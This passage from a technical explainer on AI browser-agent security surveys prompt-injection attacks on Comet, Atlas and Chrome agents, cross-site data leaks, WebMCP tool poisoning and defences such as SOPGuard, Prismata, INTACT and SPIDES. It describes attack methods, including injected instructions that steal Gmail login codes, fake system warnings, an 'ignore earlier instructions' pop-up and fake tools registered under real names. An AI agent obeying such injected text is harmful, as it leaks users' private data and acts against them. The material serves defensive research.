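4. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

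The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account. The attack worked without iframes because the agent visited the sites one after another and retained what it had read. Hiding iframes from the agent would therefore not have prevented the attack.

Perplexity introduced a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A second fix seemed to work in August, until further tests after publication showed that similar attacks were still possible.

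Perplexity had also paid for a security audit before Comet's launch. In *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes how its testers used four injection techniques to steal Gmail messages in April 2025. In one exploit, a page contained instructions for the agent to collect three fragments of text and combine them. The address of the first fragment redirected to Gmail, and the agent included the user's emails as if they were part of the page. Perplexity says the audit helped it close these gaps before launch, but a few months later Brave could still get a login code out of Gmail.

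In another exploit, the agent obeyed a fake system warning in which the testers had mistyped several words. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent. Developers would find this kind of failure hard to predict or to rule out by testing.

### Leaks from earlier pages

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often agents leak what they remember from an earlier site. In each run, the agent did a task on a page with private information, such as a bank or pharmacy account. Then the user asked it to do something ordinary on another site, such as replying to a comment, where an attacker had left instructions to include the private details. Most of the pages imitated real sites and used invented data.

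The researchers tested Comet and Atlas by hand, with three runs for each of 50 pairs of sites. The table adds up the results for three of the four combinations of product and model. A run counted only if the agent wrote exactly the details the attacker wanted.

| Product and model | Leaks on Google Forms | Leaks on X, Discord, GitHub and Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28 of 30 | 64 of 120 |
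| Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 of 30 | 70 of 120 |
| Atlas, GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 70 of 120 |

The forms probably worked best because people expect a form to ask for personal details, and the attacker controlled the whole page. On the other sites, the attacker could control only a post or comment, but more than half of the attacks worked. These attacks used handwritten texts, but automatically refined texts worked better on BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser. With GPT-5.4, its leak rates on Reddit ranged from 3% to 42% for handwritten texts and from 31% to 73% for refined ones, depending on the type of private page.

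These results include a working injection against Comet, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner didn't have. They don't show one against Claude for Chrome, even though one of the models was Claude, because Anthropic's extension has its own safeguards. Chrome with Gemini wasn't among the products either.

An agent's long-term memory can also mix up information from different websites. Near the end of their tests, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet what animals Alice liked, and it listed seven kinds from pages it had seen earlier. They suggest that a fake bank website could exploit this without injecting any instructions, by displaying a false phone number. The agent might recognise the site as fake at the time, but later give the user the number without remembering where it came from. They didn't carry out this attack.

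### A boundary that depends on the model

Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that in these products, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. An ordinary browser stops an advertiser's script from reading the shop's page, however the script is written, because the browser checks only whether the two origins match. Once an agent can read both pages and type into either, the outcome depends on whether the advertiser's text misleads the model, and the spelling mistakes showed that a small change in wording can decide that.

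The argument holds for agents with broad access, but not for every AI browser. When the user clicked a button to summarize a page in Firefox AI Mode, Firefox sent the chatbot the text of the outer page but not of its iframes. The user could see exactly what Firefox had sent, and the chatbot couldn't type or click on the page. An injected instruction could still produce a false summary, but it couldn't make the chatbot fetch an email or fill in an advertiser's text box.

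This safety made the assistants much less useful. Firefox's chatbot could summarize Dana's review but couldn't order the kettle, and it would have missed the reviews if the shop had put them in an iframe. Brave Leo and Copilot couldn't fill in forms either. All three also left out iframes from the same site, even though the same-origin policy would have allowed access to them. Developers could therefore restore some of the missing content without weakening the boundary.

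Resistance to injection may not be enough to stop an agent with broad access from leaking data. Wang and colleagues embedded a page with private data in another site and had BrowserOS summarize the whole page into a text box on that site. The agent copied the private data into the box every time, even though there was no attack. It arguably did what the user had asked, though a user might not realise that "the whole page" included another site's data. They saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites separately without an attack.

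### Responses and later changes

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave all seven companies more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft replied in detail. OpenAI declined the report because the researchers hadn't shown a full attack with a realistic injection. According to a later account from the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined it, while Anthropic and Firefox hadn't responded. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly warn users against Claude for Chrome because it can run scripts.

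OpenAI has since replaced Atlas with several products that differ in how much they share with the user's own browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote computer, where the user types passwords into a secure form that the model can't see and ChatGPT by default asks before opening a new website. The desktop app has a built-in browser with its own cookies. OpenAI also has a Chrome extension, which is for tasks that need the user's existing logins and open tabs, according to *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

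A separate browser protects every account the user hasn't opened in it. But the cloud browser keeps logins between tasks, so a user who signs in to a shop and an email account there gives the agent access to both. The separation also makes the browser less convenient. In *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, Voorhees (2026) couldn't get the cloud browser to work in Safari on a Mac, and some websites refused the login. It worked better on an iPhone, and once logged in, the agent could collect and analyse the data Voorhees wanted.

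Anthropic has released its extension more widely as Claude in Chrome. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a check that blocks actions that don't match the user's request. It also reports that no attack in the original pilot's test succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the extra detectors. That is an improvement, but the test is old and attackers have had time to find new methods. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still describes the risk as "non-zero". Users can also turn the protection off by choosing "Skip all approvals", a mode in which nothing checks the agent's actions automatically, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

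Attackers were still finding new methods in the summer of 2026. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that the security firm LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak data by presenting the request as a game.

### Rules for moving data between sites

A more reliable defence would limit what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) divides the problem into four kinds of data movement. In Trail of Bits' names for them, "context" means the agent's conversation.

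| Name | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Outside text into the conversation | The agent reads an attacker's comment |
| CTX_IN | Private data from a website into the conversation | The agent reads the user's email |
| REV_CTX_IN | Data from the conversation into the user's browser | The agent logs the user in to an attacker's account |
| CTX_OUT | Data from the conversation to the outside | The agent opens an address containing the user's name |

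With INJECTION alone, an attacker can give the user false information. Adding CTX_OUT lets the attacker leak the conversation, and adding CTX_IN as well lets them leak data from any site where the user is logged in. The attack on Comet used all three. Trail of Bits carried out such attacks on several products but didn't name the products because the companies declined to coordinate on disclosure.

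Restricting the agent to approved sites didn't always stop the leaks. In one test, the agent tried to open a nonexistent Wikipedia address that contained the stolen data. Browsers look up an address before connecting to it, so anyone able to watch unencrypted lookups could read the data.

Trail of Bits proposes applying a version of the same-origin policy to the conversation. The harness keeps a list of every origin whose content the agent has read. The agent can send requests anywhere when the list is empty, only to the listed origin when there is one, and nowhere when there are two or more. This rule doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it would block many ordinary tasks. For example, an agent couldn't compare kettles at two shops, because after reading the first shop's page it couldn't open the second's.

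SOPGuard, the defence by Wang and colleagues, tries to track where each piece of data came from instead. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin. When the agent produces new text, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which earlier pieces it used, and the new text inherits their labels. Before the agent types text *x* into a page *w*, SOPGuard applies this test:

```
ask the user if any origin in labels(x) differs from origin(w)
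```

Suppose an agent reads a delivery address at the kettle shop and a question on a forum. It can answer the question without a warning if it draws only on the forum. If the answer contains the address, the answer carries the shop's label, and the user has to approve it. Under Trail of Bits' rule, the agent couldn't have opened the forum at all after reading the shop's page.

With SOPGuard, BrowserOS leaked nothing in the standard tests, with or without an attack. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer, and success rates did not change significantly, though BrowserOS completed fewer than 60% of the tasks on the three general benchmarks even without SOPGuard. The researchers also tried five attack detectors, which worked much less well. Each either missed many attacks or wrongly flagged many clean pages. BrowseSafe, Perplexity's detector, missed 41% to 64% of the attacks, depending on the site.

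SOPGuard still relies on the model to report which data it used. Some test attacks also tried to make the model report the wrong source, and the most effective of these raised the leak rate slightly. Smaller models made more mistakes in reporting sources. Users who see many warnings also tend to approve them without reading them. Tracking sources precisely reduces this problem by avoiding unnecessary warnings.

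Wang and colleagues' checks apply when the agent types text into a page. An agent could also leak data by opening an address that contains it, so a complete defence would need to check navigation too. Forged actions are harder to catch this way, because a click on "Place order" or "Approve" may not carry any text from another site. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies injected text that makes an agent approve access the user's task never mentioned. In its defence, the server that receives the approval compares the requested access with what the task allows, so the model doesn't need to change.

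## Prismata and INTACT, two defences that use page structure

SOPGuard and Trail of Bits' rule track which website each piece of data came from. They can't distinguish the shop's "Buy now" button from Dana's review on the kettle page, because the two share an origin. The DOM shows that the button is in a form and the review is in an article, and a harness can add provenance, a record of which party wrote or changed each element. Two research systems from 2026, Prismata and INTACT, use this finer information to limit what an agent can do even after an attacker's text has misled the model.

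### Chrome's limits on origins

Chrome's agent uses the coarser boundary between websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins that Chrome keeps for each task. The agent can read content from origins on the read-only list, and can also click and type on those on the read-writable list. The component that decides which origins the task needs doesn't receive untrusted web content, so instructions on a page can't make it add one. If an iframe's origin is on neither list, the model never receives its content. On the kettle page, this would remove the advertisement but leave the reviews.

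Chrome began with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable list. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner still saw Gemini in Chrome read an iframe from another site. Either the limits didn't apply in that test or Chrome had judged the iframe relevant to the question.

### Hiding text the site can't vouch for

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) separates trusted from untrusted content within a page. The site's owner marks the elements whose content they can't vouch for, such as reviews, and the harness replaces each with a labelled placeholder. The agent works from screenshots, and the harness hides the marked content in the DOM before taking each one, so images in marked regions are hidden too.

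If the agent needs information from a review, it asks a separate model that reads only that element. The answer must be yes or no, a number, a date or one of a few options listed by the agent. An instruction from Sam's review wouldn't fit any of these formats. The researchers strengthened the attacks in WASP, a benchmark of injected posts and comments. The new attacks worked 17% of the time on an undefended agent and never with masking. On ten websites built for the study, agents completed almost as many tasks with masking as without it, but the cost rose by 5% to 84%. Some tasks on GitLab, a real platform for software projects, needed free text such as a contributor's name, and the user had to approve each answer.

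An answer of the right type can still be false. In one of the researchers' examples, the user wants to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the agent, so it queries the separate model about each project in turn. If an attacker uses a project to trick that model into answering yes, the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the masking paper, later tested false data of this kind in only six scenarios. The attacks succeeded 43% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. In 50 other scenarios, injected instructions never got through.

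For websites whose owners provide no labels, Nikolić and colleagues had a model propose labels from a copy of the DOM with all the text removed, so an attacker's words couldn't influence the labelling. The model missed none of the untrusted element types on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab.

### How Prismata labels a page

Prismata, which Villa and Tan presented in July 2026, doesn't need labels from the owner either. A click's meaning depends on the page around it, which may contain the attacker's text, so Prismata shows the labelling model as little of the page as possible.

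For each element that an agent could click or fill in, Prismata takes the path from the page's root to that element. The path to the kettle shop's button is:

```
html > body > main > form > button "Buy now"
```

A model receives this path and the user's task, and decides whether the task needs the button. Sam's review isn't on the path, so its text can't affect the decision.

Prismata also labels content by who probably wrote it: the site's developer, its users, a hosted business such as a marketplace seller, or an outside party such as an advertiser. It starts at the root and works down, showing the model each element with its ancestors but without its children or siblings. If the shop keeps its reviews in a container with the class `customer-reviews`, the model labels the container as user content before it receives any reviews, and everything inside inherits the label. An element can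 never get a more trusted label than its parent, a rule Villa and Tan adapted from a 1977 design for secure computer systems.

Another model sees only the task, and decides which of these kinds of content the agent needs at all. Ordinary code then does three things:

1. It removes content the task doesn't need from the accessibility tree.
2. It removes or disables the identifiers of elements that the agent may only read.
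3. It checks each action the agent proposes, and rejects any that exceeds the element's permission before Playwright can execute it.

When the decision about the task and the decision about authorship differ, the stricter one applies. For an element *e*:

```
permission(e) = min( task_check(path(e), task), author_check(path(e), task) )
```

The forged "Read more" line in Sam's review would still reach an agent that is summarizing the reviews, and the agent might output `click ref_7`. But the real ref_7 is "Buy now", which a summary doesn't need, so the harness should reject the click. Villa and Tan didn't test forged identifiers, but their check would work the same way regardless of what misled the model.

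### The paths Prismata doesn't cover

The method is weakest when an attacker's text lies on the path to a control and nothing above that text shows who wrote it. Suppose the kettle shop let other sellers list their products, and put each seller's description and a "Contact seller" button in the same plain `div`. The model that decides about the button would have to read the seller's text. An attack there could affect only the elements inside that `div`, so the "Buy now" button outside it would keep its correct label.

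Villa and Tan looked for such cases on 5,664 pages. Language models identified 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, of which 1,086 had something clickable or fillable inside. In 94 of those, no structural clue came first. The researchers report this as about 0.1% of all the untrusted content, but most of that content is text with no controls inside. The share is 8.7% of the 1,086 pieces that matter for this attack, which is probably a better guide for a forum or marketplace where user content often comes with buttons. Of the 94, 79 were ordinary links, and following those shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. The other 15 included buttons and text fields. All these counts depend on the models having labelled the pages correctly.

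### Prismata's results

Villa and Tan tested Prismata on WebArena against three kinds of malicious pop-up, with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent. They counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the injected content, for instance by clicking a link in it.

| Pop-up | Attack success, without and with Prismata | User's tasks completed, without and with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.9% / 26.6% |
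| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% / 2.1% | 11.2% / 24.4% |
| Says the task is complete | 92.5% / 0% | 2.3% / 24.8% |
| Says to ignore earlier instructions | 100% / 0% | 0% / 19.9% |
| Average of the three | 85.5% / 0.7% | 4.5% / 23.0% |

The agent also kept working under attack, unlike FocusAgent's, which failed almost every task with a pop-up.

Pop-ups are an easy case for Prismata, though, because almost no task needs an advertisement and the harness can remove it. Villa and Tan also adapted the pop-ups to Prismata over several rounds. The adapted pop-ups worked on 65% to 100% of 20 tasks without the defence and on none with it, although 20 tasks can't rule out a true success rate of 10%. The evidence on attacks in posts and comments is much weaker. In the WASP tests, the undefended agent fell for only one attack in 42 runs, so Prismata had almost nothing to prevent.

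The fall from 29.9% to 26.6% means that, with Prismata, the agent failed about one in nine of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Wrong labels probably explain some of this. On 20 page views that an expert also labelled, GPT-5.4 nano kept only 83% of the elements that the expert would have kept. Keeping an element that should be removed is the more dangerous error, and it was rarer. The expert would have removed only 1.3% of the elements that the model kept. But a page can have hundreds of elements, and an attacker may need only one of them to be kept.

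### How INTACT records who wrote an element

Prismata uses a model to infer its labels from the markup. INTACT, which Iqbal presented in October 2026, records which scripts create and change elements as the page loads. It adds its own script, which runs before any of the page's scripts and wraps the functions they use to make these changes. At each call, INTACT looks up which script is running and which company's domain it came from. If an advertiser's script adds a button to the kettle page, INTACT records the advertiser as the button's source. It treats changes it can't trace as untrusted.

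Browsers don't keep this record. They treat everything in the shop's document as the shop's own, whichever script wrote it. On the home pages of 1,270 popular websites, a browser attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. It missed about nine in ten of those that accept text or submit a form.

That figure probably exaggerates how much of a page comes from third parties. INTACT also counts a site's own element as third-party if an outside script has changed it, even if the script only attached code that responds to clicks. And it identifies companies by domain name, so on Sam's Club's website it treats samsclubimages.com as a third party.

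### Planning one element at a time

INTACT also changes how the model reads the page. An ordinary agent reads all of it at once, so any sentence can affect any decision. INTACT works through these steps:

1. It splits the markup into pieces of about 1,500 characters, and the model picks the piece where the user's task can best be done.
2. It shows the model the elements in that piece one by one. Each call contains the user's request, one element's markup and text, and a list of the operations chosen so far without any text from other elements.
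3. The model answers whether the task needs this element and, if so, whether to click, type or select.
4. The harness attaches the answer to that element, checks that the element supports the operation, and asks the user first if the element belongs to a third party.

Suppose the customer asks the agent to buy the kettle. When the model reaches the "Buy now" button, it outputs a click. When it reaches Sam's review, the text may lead it to try to press "Buy now" again. But its output applies to the review, a paragraph with nothing to click, so the harness rejects it. Sam can't forge an identifier either, because the model's input and output contain none.

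Iqbal tested this on 1,091 of the real pages, inserting one attack into each. Iqbal told the model, GPT-6 Luna, to follow any injected instruction, so the test measured how well the structure contains a misled model without the protection that training and classifiers can add. The table compares INTACT with a conventional planner that read the whole page in one call.

| What the attacker's text asked for | Attacks | Followed by the conventional planner | Got through INTACT's planner |
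|---|---|---|---|
| A click on someone else's element | 545 | 74.1% | 1.5% |
| Page data typed into the attacker's field, in the site's own document | 273 | 79.1% | 43.6% |
| Page data typed into the attacker's field, in an iframe | 273 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| All attacks | 1,091 | 73.1% | 12.8% |

The conventional agent would have carried out the attacker's steps, whereas INTACT's harness would at most have asked the user for permission. In most of the attacks that got through, INTACT proposed clicking the attacker's "Continue" button, which looked like the next step of a form. INTACT never copied the requested data into an attacker's field, because the model couldn't see the data when it decided about the field.

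In one of Iqbal's worked examples, a payment company embeds a card form in an online shop and adds an off-screen field with placeholder text asking what is in the cart. The conventional planner typed the product names into that field. INTACT's plan contained only the card details, and the harness would have asked the user before typing them.

### What isolation costs

A model that sees one element at a time can't compare two of them, so INTACT would struggle to find the cheapest of three kettles. Iqbal had a model judge both planners' choices for the 1,091 tasks. On 40 (3.7%), the judge found only the conventional plan appropriate. The true loss may be larger, because the judge couldn't decide on about a third of each planner's plans and rated 10.0% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones. Iqbal also didn't execute any of the plans.

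INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task on one page, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Most of that time is spent waiting for about 55 model calls, many of which run one after another. Iqbal estimates that running more calls in parallel would reduce the time to about 12.5 seconds, but hasn't built this. Cost is a smaller concern, at less than half a cent per plan.

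On 20 tasks, Prismata raised the total time spent on model calls from 1,650 seconds to 4,128. Some of those calls ran at the same time, so it would delay a user by less than the difference. The cost rose by 47%, to about 8 cents per task, with heavy reuse of labels from similar pages.

### Iqbal's criticisms of the other defences

Iqbal argues that Chrome's origin limits miss anything an outside script writes into the site's own document. If the kettle shop's advertiser used a script instead of an iframe, the teapot link would have the shop's origin, and Chrome would show it to the agent. This is a fair criticism of the limits, but Chrome has other checks. Parker describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which receives a description of each proposed action but no unfiltered web content, and blocks actions that don't serve the user's goal. Google has since described the critic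 as part of Chrome auto browse. Chrome also tries to get the user's permission before a purchase, a payment or a message. Parker gives no failure rates for these checks, so it's hard to know how much they catch of what the origin limits miss.

Iqbal objects to Untrusted Content Masking because a site's owner can't label elements that outside scripts will add later, and because one wrong label can undo most of the protection. When Nikolić and colleagues left one attacked element unmarked, attacks succeeded 6% of the time (±5 points), close to the 8% (±8 points) for a simple warning in the agent's instructions. Both figures are very uncertain, though, and even the undefended agent resisted most of the attacks. An owner can, however, mark the whole container that an advertiser's script is supposed to fill. That wouldn't help if the script wrote somewhere else, but INTACT would record that it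 had.

INTACT has a larger gap, because it trusts whatever the site's own server sends, and on many sites that includes what users write. Masking hides Sam's review if the shop has marked it, and Prismata can make it read-only, but INTACT would treat it as the shop's own text. The review still couldn't make the agent press "Buy now", but if the shop allowed links in reviews, the agent could click one of Sam's without asking the user. INTACT's records would therefore work well with labels for user content, since each covers authors the other can miss.

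### Planning around untrusted information

An agent that has read a review may act on it several steps later. Information-flow planning keeps track of this by labelling the agent's context (everything the model has read so far) as well as the page. SPIDES, the system by Zverev and colleagues, does it with Playwright's snapshots. On trusted websites, the owner adds attributes to the HTML that mark content as untrusted or list who may read it. Part of a logged-in customer's page might then look like this:

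```
- heading "Steel kettle, 1.7 litres" [ref=e5]
- paragraph "Latest review: [var_2]" [ref=e9]
- paragraph "[var_3]" [ref=e10]
- button "Buy now" [ref=e12]
```

Here var_2 holds a review and var_3 the last digits of the customer's saved card. The agent can use a variable without seeing what is in it, have a separate model process it, or reveal it. If it reveals the review, its context becomes untrusted for the rest of the task. SPIDES then applies two main rules:

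- On a site where the user may have an account, the agent can click, submit or navigate without approval only if nothing untrusted has influenced it.
- The agent can type into a form without submitting it if nothing untrusted has influenced it, or if the receiving site is allowed to read all the data involved.

In every other case, the harness prompts the user. SPIDES also blocks all scripts because it can't predict what they will do. The agent therefore couldn't use `browser_evaluate` to check the kettle order's hidden quantity.

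In tests on 28 mock websites, the researchers assumed that an attacker controlled the model's output as soon as the model read an injected instruction. No attacks succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, which doesn't restrict what happens within a single website. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SPIDES reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from about 91% to 86%. With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES raised the share from about 58% to 67%, partly because hiding passwords and phishing messages from the main model avoided some refusals.

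SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals for each completed task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes an agent, Prudentia, that reduces such requests by taking the rules into account when it plans. If a customer's email lists ten things to order, Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of approving each of the ten orders. But if the user doesn't notice a hidden instruction in the email, vouching for it gives that instruction the same trust as the rest. On WASP's web tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals, because none of the tasks depended on the untrusted text.

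### False reviews and dishonest shops

None of these systems can determine whether a review is true. If a customer asks for the best-reviewed kettle, Prismata has to let the agent read the reviews and press "Buy now", so a false review can determine which kettle it buys. Villa and Tan leave this problem to the shop's moderators and the model's judgement. Untrusted Content Masking limits the damage slightly by querying the separate model about one review at a time, so that an instruction in one review can't change how the model reads another. However, someone who posts 50 false reviews can still change the average. SPIDES would ask the customer before buying, but the customer may have no better way of checking the reviews than the agent does.

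All four research defences also assume that the website's owner is honest. For instance, if the kettle shop changed the hidden quantity, every label would still be correct. If someone had tampered with code that the shop uses, as in the invisible-field attack by Liao and colleagues, INTACT's response would depend on where the code is hosted. If the shop loads the code from another company's server, INTACT would trace the extra field to that company and ask before typing into it. If the shop has copied the code to its own server, INTACT would treat the field as the shop's.

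### Pictures

Prismata and INTACT work on text, so neither protects an agent from an altered product photo that it sees in a screenshot. A harness could still use the page's structure to locate the removed elements and cover them in the screenshot, much as Untrusted Content Masking hides elements before taking one. Villa and Tan suggest extending Prismata this way but haven't done so. Covering the photo wouldn't protect an agent that needs to look at it.

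### Asking the user

INTACT and SPIDES leave the hardest decisions to the user. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who could always tell safe requests from dangerous ones, so their 0% result is a best case.

INTACT would have requested permission on 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks. Of those, 58 involved cookie notices and 22 involved the website's own second domain, so most requests would have been for something harmless. An attacker's "Continue" button could easily get the same approval. Because INTACT records which company added the button, the harness could name that company in the request, which could make the difference easier to see.

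## WebMCP, tools that a website declares for agents

WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that lets a website declare its functions as tools, so that an agent doesn't have to infer what a page can do from the buttons and fields in a snapshot or screenshot. The kettle shop could offer a tool called `order_product`, and a customer's agent would call it without looking for "Buy now". In tests by a company that favours the proposal, agents used far fewer tokens and succeeded slightly more often with such tools than with the best alternative. WebMCP doesn't stop prompt injection, though, and it only helps on sites that provide tools.

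### How a page registers a tool

A script on the page gives the browser the tool's name, a description, the inputs it accepts and the function to run. The inputs follow JSON Schema, a notation for stating which fields some data must have and what type each one is. On the kettle page, the script might contain:

```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "order_product",
  description: "Order a product and charge the saved card.",
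  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: {
      item: { type: "string", description: "Steel kettle: K17" },
      quantity: { type: "integer", minimum: 1 },
      address: { type: "string" },
      phone: { type: "string" },
      gift_wrap: { type: "boolean" }
    },
    required: ["item", "quantity", "address", "phone", "gift_wrap"]
  },
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
  execute: async (order) => placeOrder(order)
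});
```

The agent gets the list of tools from the browser and outputs a call with a value for each input. The browser then runs `placeOrder` inside the page, where the customer is already logged in, and returns the result to the agent. The `consequentialHint` annotation marks an action that is costly or hard to undo, so the agent or the browser can ask the customer first.

Chrome for Developers (2026) also describes a simpler method, in which the developer adds attributes to an ordinary HTML form and the browser turns the form into a tool. By default, an iframe from another origin can't register tools, so the advertisement on the kettle page couldn't offer the agent a tool. A script that the shop loads from the advertiser could, however, because it runs in the shop's own document.

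WebMCP takes its way of describing tools from MCP, the protocol that Playwright's server uses. It doesn't adopt the rest of MCP, so it isn't a version of that protocol despite its name.

### Authors and browser support

Brandon Walderman, Leo Lee and Andrew Nolan of Microsoft and David Bokan, Khushal Sagar and Hannah Van Opstal of Google published the first explanation of WebMCP in August 2025, according to PyTorchKR's introduction to it (2026). Dominic Farolino of Google has since led much of the work on the specification, which is a draft from the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group. W3C hasn't adopted it as a standard or put it on the standards track. The interface has changed repeatedly. *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* (Nabors, 2026) lists several functions that the editors removed or moved during the year, so tools written in early 2026 may need rewriting.

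The unofficial guide *WebMCP* describes the state of support as of November 5, 2026. An origin trial lets websites that sign up use an unfinished feature with ordinary visitors.

| Browser or agent | State |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Origin trial, from version 149 |
| Edge | Origin trial, from version 150 |
| Brave | Experimental, in its Leo assistant |
| ChatGPT desktop app | Supported |
| Firefox | Position under discussion |
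| Safari | Position under discussion |

Google's *Intent to Experiment* schedules the Chrome trial to run until version 156 and estimates a full release in version 157. An early version of Microsoft's *WebMCP* page listed November 17 as the end of the Edge trial.

Apple's WebKit team, which makes Safari's engine, opposes the proposal. Mozilla supports the script-based method but wants changes to it, Farolino reports in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the record of a review by W3C's Technical Architecture Group. The group hadn't reached a verdict by late October.

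### Buying the kettle with a tool

The customer from the Playwright example wants the kettle sent to a new address without gift wrap, and also wants the link to the returns policy. With the tool above, the agent could place the order in one call, shortened here:

```
order_product { item: "K17", quantity: 1, address: "4 Quay Lane, ...",
  phone: "01632 960222", gift_wrap: false }
```

| | Page snapshots | Declared tool |
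|---|---|---|
| Calls to place the order | 8, or 3 with batching | 1 |
| Input tokens on a large site | About 60,000 | A few hundred |
| Quantity | Hidden in the form | Stated in the call |
| Address of the "Returns" link | In the first snapshot | Needs another tool or a snapshot |

The token figures are rough estimates. The first assumes three calls, a harness that keeps old snapshots, and 10,000 tokens per snapshot, as in Vardanyan's calculation. The second counts only the tool's definition. If the harness also sends one snapshot with the list of tools, the input rises to about 10,000 tokens. On a page as small as the kettle shop's, tools would save very few tokens.

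A tool prevents several errors described in earlier sections. The agent can't confuse two buttons with swapped labels, use a stale identifier or type into a form behind a warning. It can still pass the wrong address, and it may miss information that the form would have shown. For example, the shop might add gift wrap by default, and if its developer left `gift_wrap` out of the schema, the agent couldn't decline it through the tool. If the agent requests one kettle, it also can't tell from the schema whether `placeOrder` will order one or ten.

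### Measured success and cost

nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026) compared declared tools with other ways of operating the same sites. It covered 49 tasks on eight sites, with at least three attempts per task for each of ten set-ups (combinations of a model and a harness). The table shows six of them.

| What the agent used | Successful attempts | Median tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
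| Declared tools, GPT | 97% | 2,584 | 7 seconds |
| Declared tools, Claude | 98% | 4,504 | 8 seconds |
| DOM and screenshots, Browser Use | 94% | 44,715 | 24 seconds |
| Screenshots, GPT | 91% | 16,315 | 23 seconds |
| Screenshots, Claude | 86% | 46,347 | 45 seconds |
| Accessibility tree, Stagehand | 84% | 14,541 | 22 seconds |

The task most like the kettle order was to register two people for an event. Every set-up succeeded in every attempt, but GPT with tools used a median of 4,269 tokens and the agent with the accessibility tree used 104,479. The difference grows with the length of the task because an agent that reads pages has to read more of them, while a tool usually returns a short result.

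The evidence on success rates is weaker. Of GPT's 26 failures from screenshots, 16 came from three tasks, so a different choice of tasks could have changed the ranking. On the four longest tasks, the tool set-ups had 15 successes out of a possible 20, while the others had 16. All five tool set-ups failed on the same task. A missing or faulty tool would explain that, since it would make every model fail.

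nekuda also has an interest in the result. Idan Levin, who works there, cited the benchmark while arguing for WebMCP in the W3C review. Several of the sites contain data made for the test, such as an event called "WebMCP Community Workshop", so the tools probably suited the tasks better than an ordinary shop's tools would.

Other kinds of tools have saved much less. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) tested three systems on WebArena. Their tools came from existing programming interfaces or from language models, not from sites through WebMCP. Adding tools generally increased token use, and only one system needed fewer steps. That system had a few simple tools per site, while the one with a very large library took more steps than it did without tools. A shop would therefore do better to offer a few tools for its main tasks than a tool for every button.

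### Instructions in tools and their results

Chrome's June 2026 guidance for agent developers describes two ways to attack an agent through WebMCP. In the first, which Chrome for Developers (2026) calls a malicious manifest, a website puts instructions in a tool's name, description or inputs. Users don't normally see this text, much like the ARIA labels in the invisible-field attack. In the second, an honest site's tool returns something an attacker wrote. If the kettle shop offered a `get_reviews` tool, the tool would pass Sam's review to the agent along with Dana's. Huang (2025) had warned of both attacks in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* while the proposal was new.

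A tool can also do something other than what its description says. For example, `order_product` could sign the customer up for a monthly delivery. The agent sees only the description and the inputs, so it would have no reason to object.

An attacker can also deceive agents through an honest site. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker had compromised a third-party script on the site. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, including a shop's checkout, and counted an attack as successful if the agent sent task data to the attacker.

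| What the attacker's script did | Successful attacks | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Registered a fake tool under a real tool's name first | 100% | 17% |
| Replaced a real tool before the agent used it | 94% | 18% |
| Added a tool described as a required step | 59% | 81% |

Fake tools with the names of real ones fooled all three models nearly every time, because nothing in the list of tools looked wrong. Most tasks failed, which might have alerted users, but Lee and colleagues point out that a better fake could return a normal-looking result. The third attack's success rate varied more by model, from 38% for Claude to 78% for GPT-5.4.

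The tests used a JavaScript substitute for WebMCP instead of Chrome's own version, so the rates in Chrome may differ. As with the invisible form fields, the added danger is that the agent may hand over details the customer never typed into the shop.

### The recommended safeguards

Chrome for Developers recommends several layers of protection for agents. Some would limit the damage even if an attacker misled the agent's model, while others work only if a model detects the attack.

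| Safeguard | What it does | Relies on a model's judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin limits | Keep the agent to sites that the task needs | Not once the limits are set |
| Confirmation | Asks the user before an action that changes something | Not if the harness enforces it |
| Length limit | Rejects tool results that are too long | No |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as data, with tags or an encoding called Base64 | Yes |
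| Classifier | Scans descriptions and results for injected instructions | Yes |
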